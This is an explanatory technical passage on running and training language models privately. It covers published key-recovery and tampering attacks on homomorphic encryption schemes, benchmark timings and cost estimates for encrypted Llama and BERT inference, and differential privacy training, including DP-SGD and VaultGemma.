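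OpenFHE, PALISADE's successor, used the stronger formula but applied it to an estimate of average noise. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered the key from a single shared result. Average estimates typically assume that errors are independent and partly cancel. Adding 10,000 ciphertexts with independent errors increases the noise about 100-fold, but adding 10,000 copies of one ciphertext increases it 10,000-fold. An attacker who chooses the computation can use such correlations to produce more noise than the estimate allows for.

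Exact schemes seemed immune because they round the noise away. Li and Micciancio had proved that IND-CPA implies the stronger definition for these schemes if decryption errors are negligibly rare. Cheon and colleagues found that popular software didn't meet this condition.

Their attack on BFV repeatedly adds an encryption of zero to itself. In the toy scheme, the sum of 42 copies of a ciphertext of zero with noise 3 has noise 126 and still decrypts to zero. Adding one more copy raises the noise to 129, and the sum decrypts to 1. The attacker can deduce that the original noise was 3, which again gives an exact equation for the key. Cheon and colleagues used this approach to break OpenFHE's default version of BFV.

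They also studied TFHE-rs, a TFHE library whose default settings gave a bootstrapping error about once in 2⁴⁰ operations. Waiting for one error would take about 300 years on a single processor thread, so they simulated the errors and recovered the whole key after 256 of them. Larger parameters make errors rarer but slow the computation.

Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) reported considerable confusion about how to set up CKKS securely after these attacks. Some current systems still don't claim the stronger guarantee. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, the survival study that split a CKKS key among several sites, used OpenFHE's default mode without flooding. For results shared with a party that also sees the ciphertexts, it advises setting the noise for the exact computation and number of queries.

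*HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models on encrypted data from several owners, adds noise only eight times as large as the noise in a fresh ciphertext. The paper acknowledges that full flooding would probably reduce precision and that repeated queries could make the shortfall in noise exploitable. But the need for accuracy can't determine how much noise is enough, and *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) argues that the noise must be large enough to hide the original error even if it makes the result unusable.

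### When the server changes the computation

All these attacks work even if the server follows the protocol. A malicious server can also tamper with the data, because the property that allows computation on ciphertexts also allows changes to the messages they encrypt. If the server adds 256 to the second number of (101, 924), it gets (101, 156) modulo 1024. This decrypts to 515, or 2 × 256 + 3, so the message has changed from 1 to 2. The server doesn't need the key to do this, and the hospital can't detect the change from the ciphertext.

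The provider could also run a smaller, cheaper model than the one the hospital paid for, or ignore the note and use the public key to encrypt an answer of its own. IND-CPA covers only what the server learns, so none of this would violate it.

Tampering can also reveal the key if the server sees how the hospital reacts. Suppose the server knows that (101, 924) encrypts 1, and that the hospital resubmits a request whenever the answer is garbled. The server adds a small number to 924 and watches for a resubmission. The message stays 1 if the server adds up to 124, but changes to 2 at 125, because 259 + 125 is 384, halfway between 256 and 512. Once the server finds this threshold, it can work out that the original value was 259 and solve for the key. It needs only eight reactions to find the threshold if it halves the range of possibilities each time.

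*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) studies attacks of this type. Similarly, in one of Naskrecki's eight failures, a scheme revealed whether a ciphertext's noise was above a threshold by accepting or rejecting the ciphertext. A hospital should therefore avoid automatic retries or error reports that depend on decrypted content.

Verifiable computing would let the hospital check the server's work. As Allen and colleagues explain, the server supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program on a given input, and checking the proof normally takes much less work than repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof would also keep the weights secret. The provider could publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then prove that it used those weights on the hospital's ciphertext.

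Producing such a proof usually takes far more computation than running the program. Here it would have to cover every polynomial operation, including those in bootstrapping. There appears to be no published figure from 2025 or 2026 for how much computation it takes to prove a complete encrypted run of a large language model. If, for example, the proof made the process a thousand times slower, one minute of encrypted computation would become almost 17 hours.

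A check that takes less computation is to mix in test notes whose correct answers the hospital already knows. The server can't distinguish them from real notes if their encrypted forms look alike. This can catch a server that tampers often, but one that tampers with 1% of requests would pass 100 tests about 37% of the time.

### What Themis leaves unprotected

Fan and colleagues designed Themis, the encrypted Llama-3-8B system, to protect the prompt and everything the model derives from it from an honest-but-curious server. They explicitly exclude malicious servers, side channels and attacks that make the service unavailable from their threat model. They treat the prompt's length, the running time, the cryptographic parameters, and the model's architecture and weights as public.

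The hospital can hide the prompt's length by padding every note to the same length. The running time should then reveal little, because the server performs the same sequence of operations for every prompt of a given length.

Treating the weights as public makes sense for an open model such as Llama, but the provider in the hospital example fine-tuned its own model. A cloud operator that copied the unencrypted weights could query the copy as often as it liked to look for memorised patient records, and it would not need to decrypt the hospital's note.

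The client also needs the model's full embedding table to look up each token's row of numbers. With about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per row, the table contains roughly 524 million numbers, or about 6.5% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model. A provider that wanted to keep all its weights secret would need another way to do this step.

### Equivariant encryption

Some proposals offer encrypted inference with almost no extra running time by using a different kind of protection from homomorphic encryption. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents "equivariant encryption", which applies a secret transformation to the data and a matching one to the model. The server runs the transformed model, and the client reverses the transformation on the answer. In a test with Llama 3.1-8B and 256 requests at a time, this took 292 seconds, compared with 294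 for the ordinary model.

Buban and colleagues attribute its security to a "large combinatorial space", meaning that an attacker would have too many possible transformations to try. They give no hardness proof comparable to the one for CKKS. In their threat analysis, they consider an attacker who intercepts scrambled tokens and searches for the mapping back to the originals. With 128,000 tokens, there are far too many possible orderings to search by brute force. They also discuss random sampling, repeated swaps, and clues from grammar and word frequency, but they don't prove that a better attack would be slow.

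The number of keys is a poor measure of security. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 2⁸⁸ keys, yet people can break it by hand using letter frequencies.

A fixed token mapping also fails the indistinguishability game. An attacker can submit "pain pain" and "chest pain", then check whether the scrambled note that comes back repeats a token. This works every time, whatever the vocabulary size. Changing the mapping for each note wouldn't help, because the repetition is within a single note.

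The method may have another weakness because it is exact. Buban and colleagues report that it supports functions such as SiLU without approximation. SiLU acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before or after applying it gives the same result, but mixing them generally doesn't. If the transformation mainly reorders numbers, the weights keep their original values in a different order, and a server running an open model could work out that order by comparing them with the published weights.

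## The cost of running a language model under homomorphic encryption

Unlike equivariant encryption, CKKS greatly slows inference. A language model under CKKS currently takes thousands of times as long to run as it does ordinarily. A hospital could get a yes-or-no answer about a short note in a minute or two, but a 300-token answer would take hours.

### Measured running times

The usual benchmark is prefill for Llama-3-8B with 128 encrypted tokens, a shorter input than many clinical notes. Prefill ends with the scores for the first token of the answer. Fan and colleagues ran Themis on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) used up to eight H100s, as well as the older A100 and the newer B200. Park and colleagues later built Sylph for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) quoted Sylph's times and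 rebuilt its method from the Sylph paper, because its code is not public.

| System | GPU | Time on one GPU | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | H100 | 366.4 s | – |
| Cerium | H100 | 370 s | 62 s |
| Cerium | B200 | 241 s | 43 s |
| Sylph | RTX PRO 6000 | 116 s | 20 s |
| TurboFHE | RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |
| TurboFHE | H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | A100 | 156.7 s | 41.2 s |

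On a single H100, TurboFHE is almost four times as fast as Themis or Cerium. Most of the speedup seems to come from Sylph's method. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's method in both their own framework and Cerium's, one transformer block took about 10.6 seconds in each. With Sylph's method, the 32 blocks take an average of about 3 seconds each.

One likely reason is the way Park and colleagues multiply by the weights. Fan and colleagues explain that this method writes the activations directly into the coefficients of a polynomial instead of into slots. The step then becomes a few ordinary matrix multiplications, for which fast software already exists. The server then has to convert the data back to slots, which uses up levels.

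BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model from Google, has a longer record of encrypted runs. In 2025 THOR, a system for encrypted inference, reported 602 seconds for 128 tokens on one A100 GPU. Cerium brought this down to 66.1 seconds and TurboFHE to 24.6. TurboFHE used the same type of GPU as THOR and kept its packing, polynomials and encryption parameters, so the 24.5-fold speedup came from better software. Software alone won't keep producing gains of that size indefinitely, but they show that the early runs were much slower than the hardware allowed.

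Decoding is much slower. Yu and colleagues calculate that Cachemir takes 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on one A100, based on separate timings of the model's parts that add up to 3.02 seconds per block. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes about eight hours. Park and colleagues' earlier system ran Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 gaming cards. It needed 85 seconds for a 4,096-token prompt with the last 128 tokens encrypted, then 33 seconds per output token, so generating 300 tokens would take almost three hours.

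A hospital that needs only a yes-or-no answer can stop after prefill. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest similar uses, such as predicting a disease from genetic data or searching a law firm's documents, where a delay of tens of seconds matters less than secrecy.

### An estimate of the slowdown

We can roughly estimate the speed of ordinary decoding from an A100's memory bandwidth and compare Cachemir with that estimate.

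1. Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes.
2. To produce one token, the GPU reads every weight once. An A100 reads 2.04 terabytes per second, so this takes about 7.8 milliseconds.
3. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 16 billion operations in total. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes only 0.05 milliseconds and the memory sets the pace.
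4. Cachemir's 96.6 seconds is about 12,000 times as long as 7.8 milliseconds.

Real software rarely reaches the full memory speed. At half speed, the slowdown would be about 6,000.

For prefill, the GPU reads the weights once for all 128 tokens. An H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds for this and about 2 milliseconds for the arithmetic. TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds is about 20,000 times the longer of these. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for the unencrypted model on an H100, which puts the slowdown at about 3,000 times. Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that gives a range of thousands to tens of thousands of times longer on current processors, and both figures fall within it.

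These ratios understate the overhead of encryption because they compare one encrypted request with one ordinary request. An ordinary server can answer 64 users at once, reading the weights only once per step for all of them. If that step still took 7.8 milliseconds, each token would use 0.12 milliseconds of GPU time, and Cachemir's token would use almost 800,000 times as much. Encrypted requests can also share some work, such as preparing the weights, but each one needs a lot of memory. Jayashankar and colleagues leave batching encrypted requests to future work.

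They also leave energy efficiency to future work. An A100 draws at most about 400 watts, so eight hours of decoding would use up to 3.2 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the server and its cooling. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, the 300-token answer costs about $16, which is expensive for a chatbot but perhaps not for a medical test. Prefill alone, at 94.5 seconds on one H100, would cost about five cents at the same assumed price.

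### Where the time goes

In Themis, a typical block takes 11.12 seconds. Multiplying by the weights accounts for about half of this (5.65 seconds, including the activation function). Bootstrapping takes 2.30 seconds, attention 1.40, rearranging data between steps 1.27, and normalisation 0.49.

With THOR's packing, preparing the weights alone took 30.33 seconds per block. Themis cut this to 1.07 seconds by reusing the converted weights.

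Rotations took most of the time spent multiplying ciphertexts together. In a separate measurement of THOR's packing, they took 3.88 of the 4.94 seconds needed to score queries against keys. Themis arranges the queries and keys so that softmax can use the scores in the order they come out, which avoids many rotations.

Each rotation uses a large evaluation key, and the keys for one model typically total 10 to 50 gigabytes. Fetching them can take longer than the arithmetic. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, can do about three times as many integer operations per second as the H100 but has about half the memory bandwidth. The H100 was still faster on BERT-Base, and You and colleagues traced most of its lead to the steps that read prepared weights and evaluation keys.

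Bootstrapping, which refreshes ciphertexts, takes a larger share of the time in decoding than in prefill. Cerium bootstraps 5,890 times during prefill for Llama-3-8B. At 19.5 milliseconds each on one H100, this would take 115 seconds, about a third of the total. During decoding in Cachemir, bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per block, or 59%. Refreshing a ciphertext takes the same time whether it holds data from one token or eight, and decoding processes only one new token at a time.

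Greater precision also requires more bootstrapping. The server approximates functions such as softmax by repeating a calculation, and each repetition improves the result but uses up levels, so the server has to bootstrap sooner (Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues, 2026).

### Memory and accuracy

Llama-3-8B's weights normally take up 16 gigabytes. As polynomials for Cerium, they would take up 112 terabytes, because each weight appears in many polynomials with very large coefficients. Cerium packs the weights in patterns that repeat at regular intervals, which makes most of each polynomial redundant. Leaving out the redundant part reduces the total to 982 gigabytes.

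That is still about twelve times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100, so Cerium keeps the weights in the server's main memory and loads each layer's weights just before the GPU needs them. This cut the time on a B200 from 3,334 seconds to 275. Themis converts weights as it runs and uses at most 58.9 gibibytes of GPU memory.

The loss of accuracy looks small in the tests so far. Yu and colleagues replaced functions in Llama-3-8B with approximations. The approximate model scored 71.57% on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and the original scored 71.32%. Both had a perplexity of 8.83 on Wikipedia text. Cerium's encrypted BERT-Base scored 69.3% on a reasoning test, the same as the unencrypted model. In TurboFHE, the decrypted activations at the end of Llama-3-8B differed from the correct ones by 0.035%.

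None of these tests measures a long encrypted answer. Jayashankar and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions because standard benchmarks don't fit in 128 tokens. An error that changes one token also changes the input to every later step, so the hospital would need to test complete answers on clinical text.

### Why eight GPUs give only a fourfold speed-up

With Sylph's method, eight GPUs run Llama-3-8B only 3.74 to 3.95 times as fast as one. You et al. attribute the limited speedup to the longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the previous one to finish. This chain consists mainly of the large matrix products in attention and the repeated bootstrapping in softmax and normalisation.

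Suppose, as a simplification, that part of the work can run on only one GPU at a time and the rest splits perfectly. A speed-up of 3.74 on eight GPUs then implies that this part takes about 16% of the single-GPU running time. On an H100 it takes 15 seconds, so adding GPUs could not reduce the total time below 15 seconds.

The server can split a single step across GPUs, but then they have to exchange data. CKKS software stores each large coefficient as a set of remainders. For example, the remainders of a number modulo 3 and modulo 5 identify it among the numbers from 0 to 14:

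| Number | Remainder modulo 3 | Remainder modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 × 4 = 28, or 13 modulo 15 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 4 = 8, or 3 |

One GPU can do the calculations modulo 3 while another does those modulo 5. But key switching combines the remainders, so the GPUs must exchange data for every rotation or multiplication of ciphertexts.

Bootstrapping consists largely of such steps. Eight H100s completed a single bootstrap only 1.63 times as fast as one H100, even though a fast switch connects them. On RTX 4090s, which have much slower links, TurboFHE's planner put the whole bootstrap on one card because splitting it would have taken longer. Giving each GPU its own ciphertext to refresh is more efficient, but this works only when several ciphertexts are ready at once.

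Cerium's method scales better, with speed-ups of 5.56 to 6.34 on eight GPUs in tests by You and colleagues, probably because it has more work to divide. It remains slower overall. In Cerium's own plan for eight H100s, the GPUs sent results to others that didn't need them, and one GPU spent 54% of the time waiting. TurboFHE's planner reduced the waiting to between 11% and 23% by measuring how long each task takes before assigning it.

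A provider with many customers could avoid most of this loss by giving each request its own GPU. Eight H100s would then finish eight prompts in 94.5 seconds, or one every 11.8 seconds. Using all eight GPUs on one prompt at a time would take 25.3 seconds per prompt. Each hospital would wait longer, but the provider would serve about twice as many hospitals in the same time.

### GPUs and dedicated chips

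Several companies are building processors designed only for homomorphic encryption. The best documented is Heracles, which Intel demonstrated in early 2026. Intel developed it under a programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, according to Intel's *Encrypted Computing*. The chip has 64 compute cores and 48 gigabytes of fast memory, according to a summary on daily.dev. In the demonstration, it checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds for an Intel Xeon server processor. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes on Heracles and 17 days on the Xeon.

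Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) reports that Heracles was 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as the 24-core Xeon across seven operations. Heracles would probably reduce the slowdown of encrypted language models by less than this, because they already run on GPUs. Cachemir's GPU version was 158 times as fast as its version for a larger Xeon, and dividing by 158 leaves Heracles with a lead of roughly 7 to 35 times over a GPU. This estimate is crude because the two comparisons use different operations, and it may be too high because a GPU's lead over the smaller Xeon would be greater.

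Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept, and the reported tests don't include a language model. The chip's 48 gigabytes of memory would hold about a twentieth of Cerium's compressed weights. Loading all 982 gigabytes over a PCIe 5.0 connection, at 63 gigabytes per second, would take about 16 seconds however fast the chip was. Converting the weights on the chip could avoid this delay but would add computation.

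Memory also limits smaller designs. *YATA* (Matsuoka and Sato, 2026) presents a fabricated chip for the most demanding step of TFHE bootstrapping. The paper identifies memory bandwidth as the main bottleneck, which the design reduces by compressing the bootstrapping key.

Larger speedups are claimed for other chips, but these exist only as simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200s with three such designs, mostly on small workloads. The GPUs roughly matched CraterLake, while ARK was 2.3 times as fast as the GPUs and an eight-chip version of Cinnamon was 4.4 times as fast. The three designs fix their schedules in advance and can't fetch data from the server's main memory as they run, so Jayashankar and colleagues argue that none of them could run Llama-3-8B.

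If a future chip ran Cachemir ten times as fast as an A100 does, each token would still take almost ten seconds, and a 300-token answer about 48 minutes. A tenfold gain would make much more difference to prefill, where it would cut TurboFHE's time from 94.5 seconds to under ten.

### Does the cost grow exponentially with depth?

One argument against encrypting large AI computations is that their running time would be λ⁴ × 2ᴸ, where λ is the security level and L is the number of multiplications in sequence. If this were right, each additional multiplication would double the running time, and no hardware could run long sequences in a practical amount of time.

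The measurements contradict the formula. The polynomials in Themis have a combined depth of 1,290 over 32 blocks, or about 40 levels per block. Under the formula, adding one block would multiply the running time by 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. One block actually takes 11.12 seconds and all 32 take 366.4 seconds, slightly more than 32 times as long. A small excess is expected because a few blocks need extra rounds of softmax.

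If the server neither rescaled nor bootstrapped, the bit length of the numbers would grow exponentially with each level of multiplication. Squaring a 10-bit number gives a 20-bit number, squaring that gives 40 bits, and after L squarings the result has 10 × 2ᴸ bits. With rescaling, each extra level adds only a fixed number of bits to the starting modulus. In Cachemir, the same matrix multiplication took seven times as long at level 13 as at level 1, whereas doubling at every level would have made it take 4,096 times as long.

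Bootstrapping refreshes the ciphertext, so longer computations don't need a larger modulus. If each refresh provides 13 levels, a chain of 1,300 multiplications needs 100 refreshes. Refreshes don't get slower as the computation proceeds, so for a fixed security level the total running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. The time per refresh is also falling. *Sub Millisecond TFHE Bootstrapping on GPU* reports 811 microseconds for an encrypted bit on one H100.

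Depth still affects the waiting time, because refreshes in a chain must happen one after another. This is one reason that eight GPUs don't give an eightfold speed-up. Deep models can be run, but the wait grows in proportion to their depth.

### Longer inputs and larger models

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the input length. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the bottleneck for long documents. In a Themis block, attention takes 1.40 seconds and everything else takes 9.72. Going from 128 to 512 tokens would multiply the attention time by about 16 and the remaining time by about 4, for a total of 61 seconds per block. By this rough estimate, prefill for a 512-token note would take Themis about 34 minutes.

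Zhu and colleagues avoid the comparisons by using Mamba, a type of model that reads tokens in order and updates a running summary. Their 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100, or 36 minutes on four. This was faster than the time *AEGIS* (2026) reported for BERT-Base on four GPUs at the same length. But FESC uses secure multi-party computation for the functions that CKKS handles badly, so the hospital's own computer has to take part throughout.

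Published runs of complete encrypted models appear to stop at about 8 billion weights, so the time and memory needed for a larger model have to be extrapolated. Llama-3-70B has nearly nine times as many weights, in 80 blocks instead of 32, and its rows are twice as wide. It would need about nine times as many weight multiplications and about five times as much bootstrapping. Given enough memory, TurboFHE's time would rise from 94.5 seconds to between 8 and 14 minutes. Memory would be an obstacle, though, because the weights would take up about 8.6 terabytes in Cerium's compressed form.

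Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which reduce computation by sending each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Under homomorphic encryption, the server can't read the token to determine which sub-networks it needs, so it would have to run all of them and combine the results under encryption. For a model that normally uses a twentieth of its weights per token, the weight multiplications would take about 20 times as much computation, on top of the ordinary slowdown from encryption.

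### Training on encrypted data

Training under encryption is harder because updating the weights with encrypted data leaves them encrypted too, which slows every multiplication by them. Training also requires a backward pass through the model to work out how each weight should change.

Current research mostly reduces the problem to fine-tuning a small part of the model. *Felid* (2026) uses LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It multiplies encrypted data by known weights 32 to 63 times as fast as an earlier system by Rho and colleagues, and handles the encrypted LoRA matrices 6.6 to 14.5 times as fast. It also computes some functions during bootstrapping instead of before it, which reduces the number of bootstraps by a factor of 2.5. These comparisons are with another encrypted system, so they don't show how much slower encrypted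 fine-tuning is than ordinary fine-tuning.

Ronaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 378,035 notes. At TurboFHE's speed, one forward pass over these notes would take 4.4 years on a single H100, assuming 500 tokens per note. The backward pass typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so a full round of training would take about 13 years, or five days on 1,000 GPUs. LoRA would avoid part of the backward pass, but the encrypted matrices and longer inputs would add work.

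The trained matrices also come out encrypted. If several hospitals contributed records under a shared key, they would have to decrypt the result before the provider could use it normally. A CKKS result also needs noise flooding before anyone releases it.

Training a model from scratch under encryption is far beyond current systems. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, doing this under encryption would take about a million GPU-years, or ten years on 100,000 H100s.

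## Differential privacy as a limit on what outputs reveal

Training under encryption hides patients' records from whoever runs the machines, but it doesn't change what the finished model has memorised, so the clerk could still get a neighbour's history from its answers. Preventing this requires changing the training so that no single record has much effect on the model's answers. Differential privacy sets a limit on that effect.

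### The definition

Suppose we train a model twice, once with a certain patient's record and once without it. An observer sees one of the two models, or an answer from it, and tries to work out whether the record was used in training. If that model or answer would be nearly as likely with the record as without it, the observer learns little.

In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, turned this idea into a definition. In current notation, a randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs:

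Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0 the two probabilities are identical. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by up to about 10%, and at ε = 1 by up to a factor of e, about 2.7.

The 2006 paper compares datasets that differ in the contents of one record. Work on training usually compares datasets with and without one record. Under that second definition, changing a record's contents counts as one removal and one addition, which doubles ε.

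The definition is deliberately stricter than one based on an average. Dwork and colleagues consider a program that picks one of n patients at random and publishes that patient's record. Changing one record alters the distribution of outputs by only 1/n, yet every output exposes a patient. The program fails the definition for any ε, because a record has a 1/n chance of being published if it is in the data and no chance if it isn't.

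Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, relaxed the condition by adding a small allowance, δ, for unlikely events:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is too large, this definition again allows the bad program. A program that published each of 100,000 records with probability 0.00001 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, and would expose one patient on average. So δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

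### Noise for a count

Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise y with density proportional to e^(−ε|y|/s), where s is the sensitivity.

Say the count is 41 with a certain patient and 40 without, and ε is 1. If the hospital publishes 43.2, the noise was either 2.2 or 3.2, and 2.2 is e times as likely. If it publishes 40.5, the noise was either -0.5 or 0.5, which are equally likely. No published number is more than e times as likely under one possibility as under the other. The noise exceeds 3 in either direction only about 5% of the time. Its size doesn't depend on the number of patients, so it hardly affects a count of 40,000 but could badly distort a count of 4.

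An observer who thinks it 50% likely that the patient was in the count starts with odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the published number can raise the odds to at most 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. An observer who starts at 0.5% can reach at most 1.3%. Because this limit applies to each output separately, it rules out the earlier program that revealed a patient's HIV status while leaking very little on average.

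The Gaussian mechanism adds bell-curve noise instead. For values far from the true count, the ratio between the two probabilities can exceed e^ε, and δ allows for these cases. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues show that a variance of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough for a count when ε is at most 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.9. Laplace noise has a smaller standard deviation at the same ε, so it is better for a single count.

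Gaussian noise is better for long lists of numbers. Laplace noise has to grow with the sum of the changes one record can make, while Gaussian noise grows with their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). If one record can change 10,000 numbers by 1 each, the sum is 10,000 but the length is 100. Each number then needs Laplace noise of scale 10,000, or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 490. A language model has billions of weights, so private training uses Gaussian noise.

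### Repeated releases

If the hospital publishes several noisy statistics about the same patients, an observer can combine them. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues prove that T releases, each with privacy loss (ε, δ), together have a loss of at most (Tε, Tδ), even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Ten releases at ε = 1 can total ε = 10, which allows the observer's odds to rise by a factor of about 22,000, so the observer who started at 50% could reach 99.995%. To prevent this, the hospital can set a privacy budget and stop answering when the releases have used it up.

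The simple total describes a worst case that rarely happens. When the true count is 41, each noisy release has a one-in-two chance of landing at 41 or above, where the result is more likely under a count of 41 than under 40 by the full factor of e. All ten releases land there only once in 1,024 times. A typical set of ten is about 40 times as likely under a count of 41 as under 40, which is still strong evidence.

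Tighter accounting methods track the probability of each amount of privacy loss instead of adding up the worst cases. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* lists several, including Rényi, zero-concentrated and Gaussian differential privacy. These methods help most when there are many releases. A hundred Gaussian releases of the same number reveal exactly as much as one release with a tenth of the noise, so the loss grows roughly tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

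### From ε to bits

A factor of e is about 1.44 bits, so under the original definition, a release at ε = 1 (with δ = 0) can reveal at most about 1.44 bits about one record's contents. In Smith's terms, it can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the patient's diagnosis by at most about 2.7. Mutual information has the same limit but is usually much lower, because few outputs reach the worst case.

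The limit grows with the number of records. Each changed record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so the limit for k records is kε. Ronaghi and colleagues' training data covered 26,948 patients. At ε = 1 per patient, a release could carry up to about 39,000 bits, or almost 5 kilobytes, about all of them together. Differential privacy can therefore protect each patient while allowing the release to reveal a lot about the hospital as a whole, such as how often it misses a diagnosis. For a short answer, the 2ⁿ bound gives a tighter limit on the total.

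### Training a model privately

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, describe how it changes ordinary training:

1. The training software picks a random batch of examples.
2. For each example separately, it computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to adjust the weights to fit that example.
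3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number, and divides by the batch size.
5. It uses the noisy average to adjust the weights.
6. It updates the total privacy loss, and stops before the total exceeds the budget.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the sum, and the noise hides a change of that size. Choosing batches at random also helps, because most steps don't use a given example and an observer can't tell which ones do.

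If the trainer really added the noise, the guarantee covers everything that anyone later computes from the weights. Answering a question doesn't touch the records again, so the clerk can ask a million questions without using any more of the privacy budget, and the same limit applies to a thief who copies the weights. Private training also leaves the model's speed unchanged. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) compared methods on small models for sensor data. The privately trained models ran at nearly normal speed, about a thousand times as fast as under homomorphic encryption, but their accuracy fell by up to 35%.

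### VaultGemma

As of 2026, Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion weights, is probably still the largest openly released language model pretrained with differential privacy. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Private training needs very large batches. VaultGemma's noise has a standard deviation of 0.614C for each weight, so its total length over a billion weights is about 19,000C. In an ordinary batch of 1,000 examples, the gradients, each clipped to a length of at most C, could add up to at most 1,000C, and the noise would be 19 times as large as the strongest possible signal. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences. *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) concludes that private training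 calls for a much smaller model and a much larger batch than usual.

The training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and processed a calculated total of about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. That is about 3.5 times as many as Meta used for Llama-3-8B, a model eight times the size.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
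| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size, does far better than VaultGemma. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, as expected, since differential privacy suppresses details found in only a few places. On a test of reasoning about social situations, VaultGemma scored 46.2%, only three points behind. Sinha and McKenna put VaultGemma about five years behind ordinary models, roughly level with GPT-2.

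### What counts as one record

VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to a single sequence, but a person's information may be in many sequences. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and could sample the same document up to seven times. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues say the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Seven copies of a sequence therefore have a combined ε of up to 14, which allows them to change an output's probability by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

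The same problem would arise if the model provider protected each clinical note separately. Ronaghi and colleagues' data contained about 14 notes per patient, so an ε of 2 per note would mean an ε of up to 28 for an average patient, which allows an output's probability to change by a factor of over a trillion. The provider should instead treat all of a patient's notes as one record and clip their combined gradient. Sinha and McKenna also prefer protection per user where it is clear which data belong to whom.

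Even per-patient protection doesn't fully cover facts that patients' records share. Suppose five relatives in the data all have the same hereditary disease. At ε = 1 per patient, the limit for the family is ε = 5, so an observer who thought it 50% likely that the family carried the disease could become up to 99.3% sure. The observer could then draw conclusions about a sixth relative who was never a patient.

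Differential privacy gives little protection to a fact that many patients' records contain, because removing any one record leaves the fact in the others. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially can't supply a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. This makes the method useful, since a medical model has to learn which drugs interact. But the model could also learn the code to the medicine cabinet if staff had copied it into 300 patients' notes.

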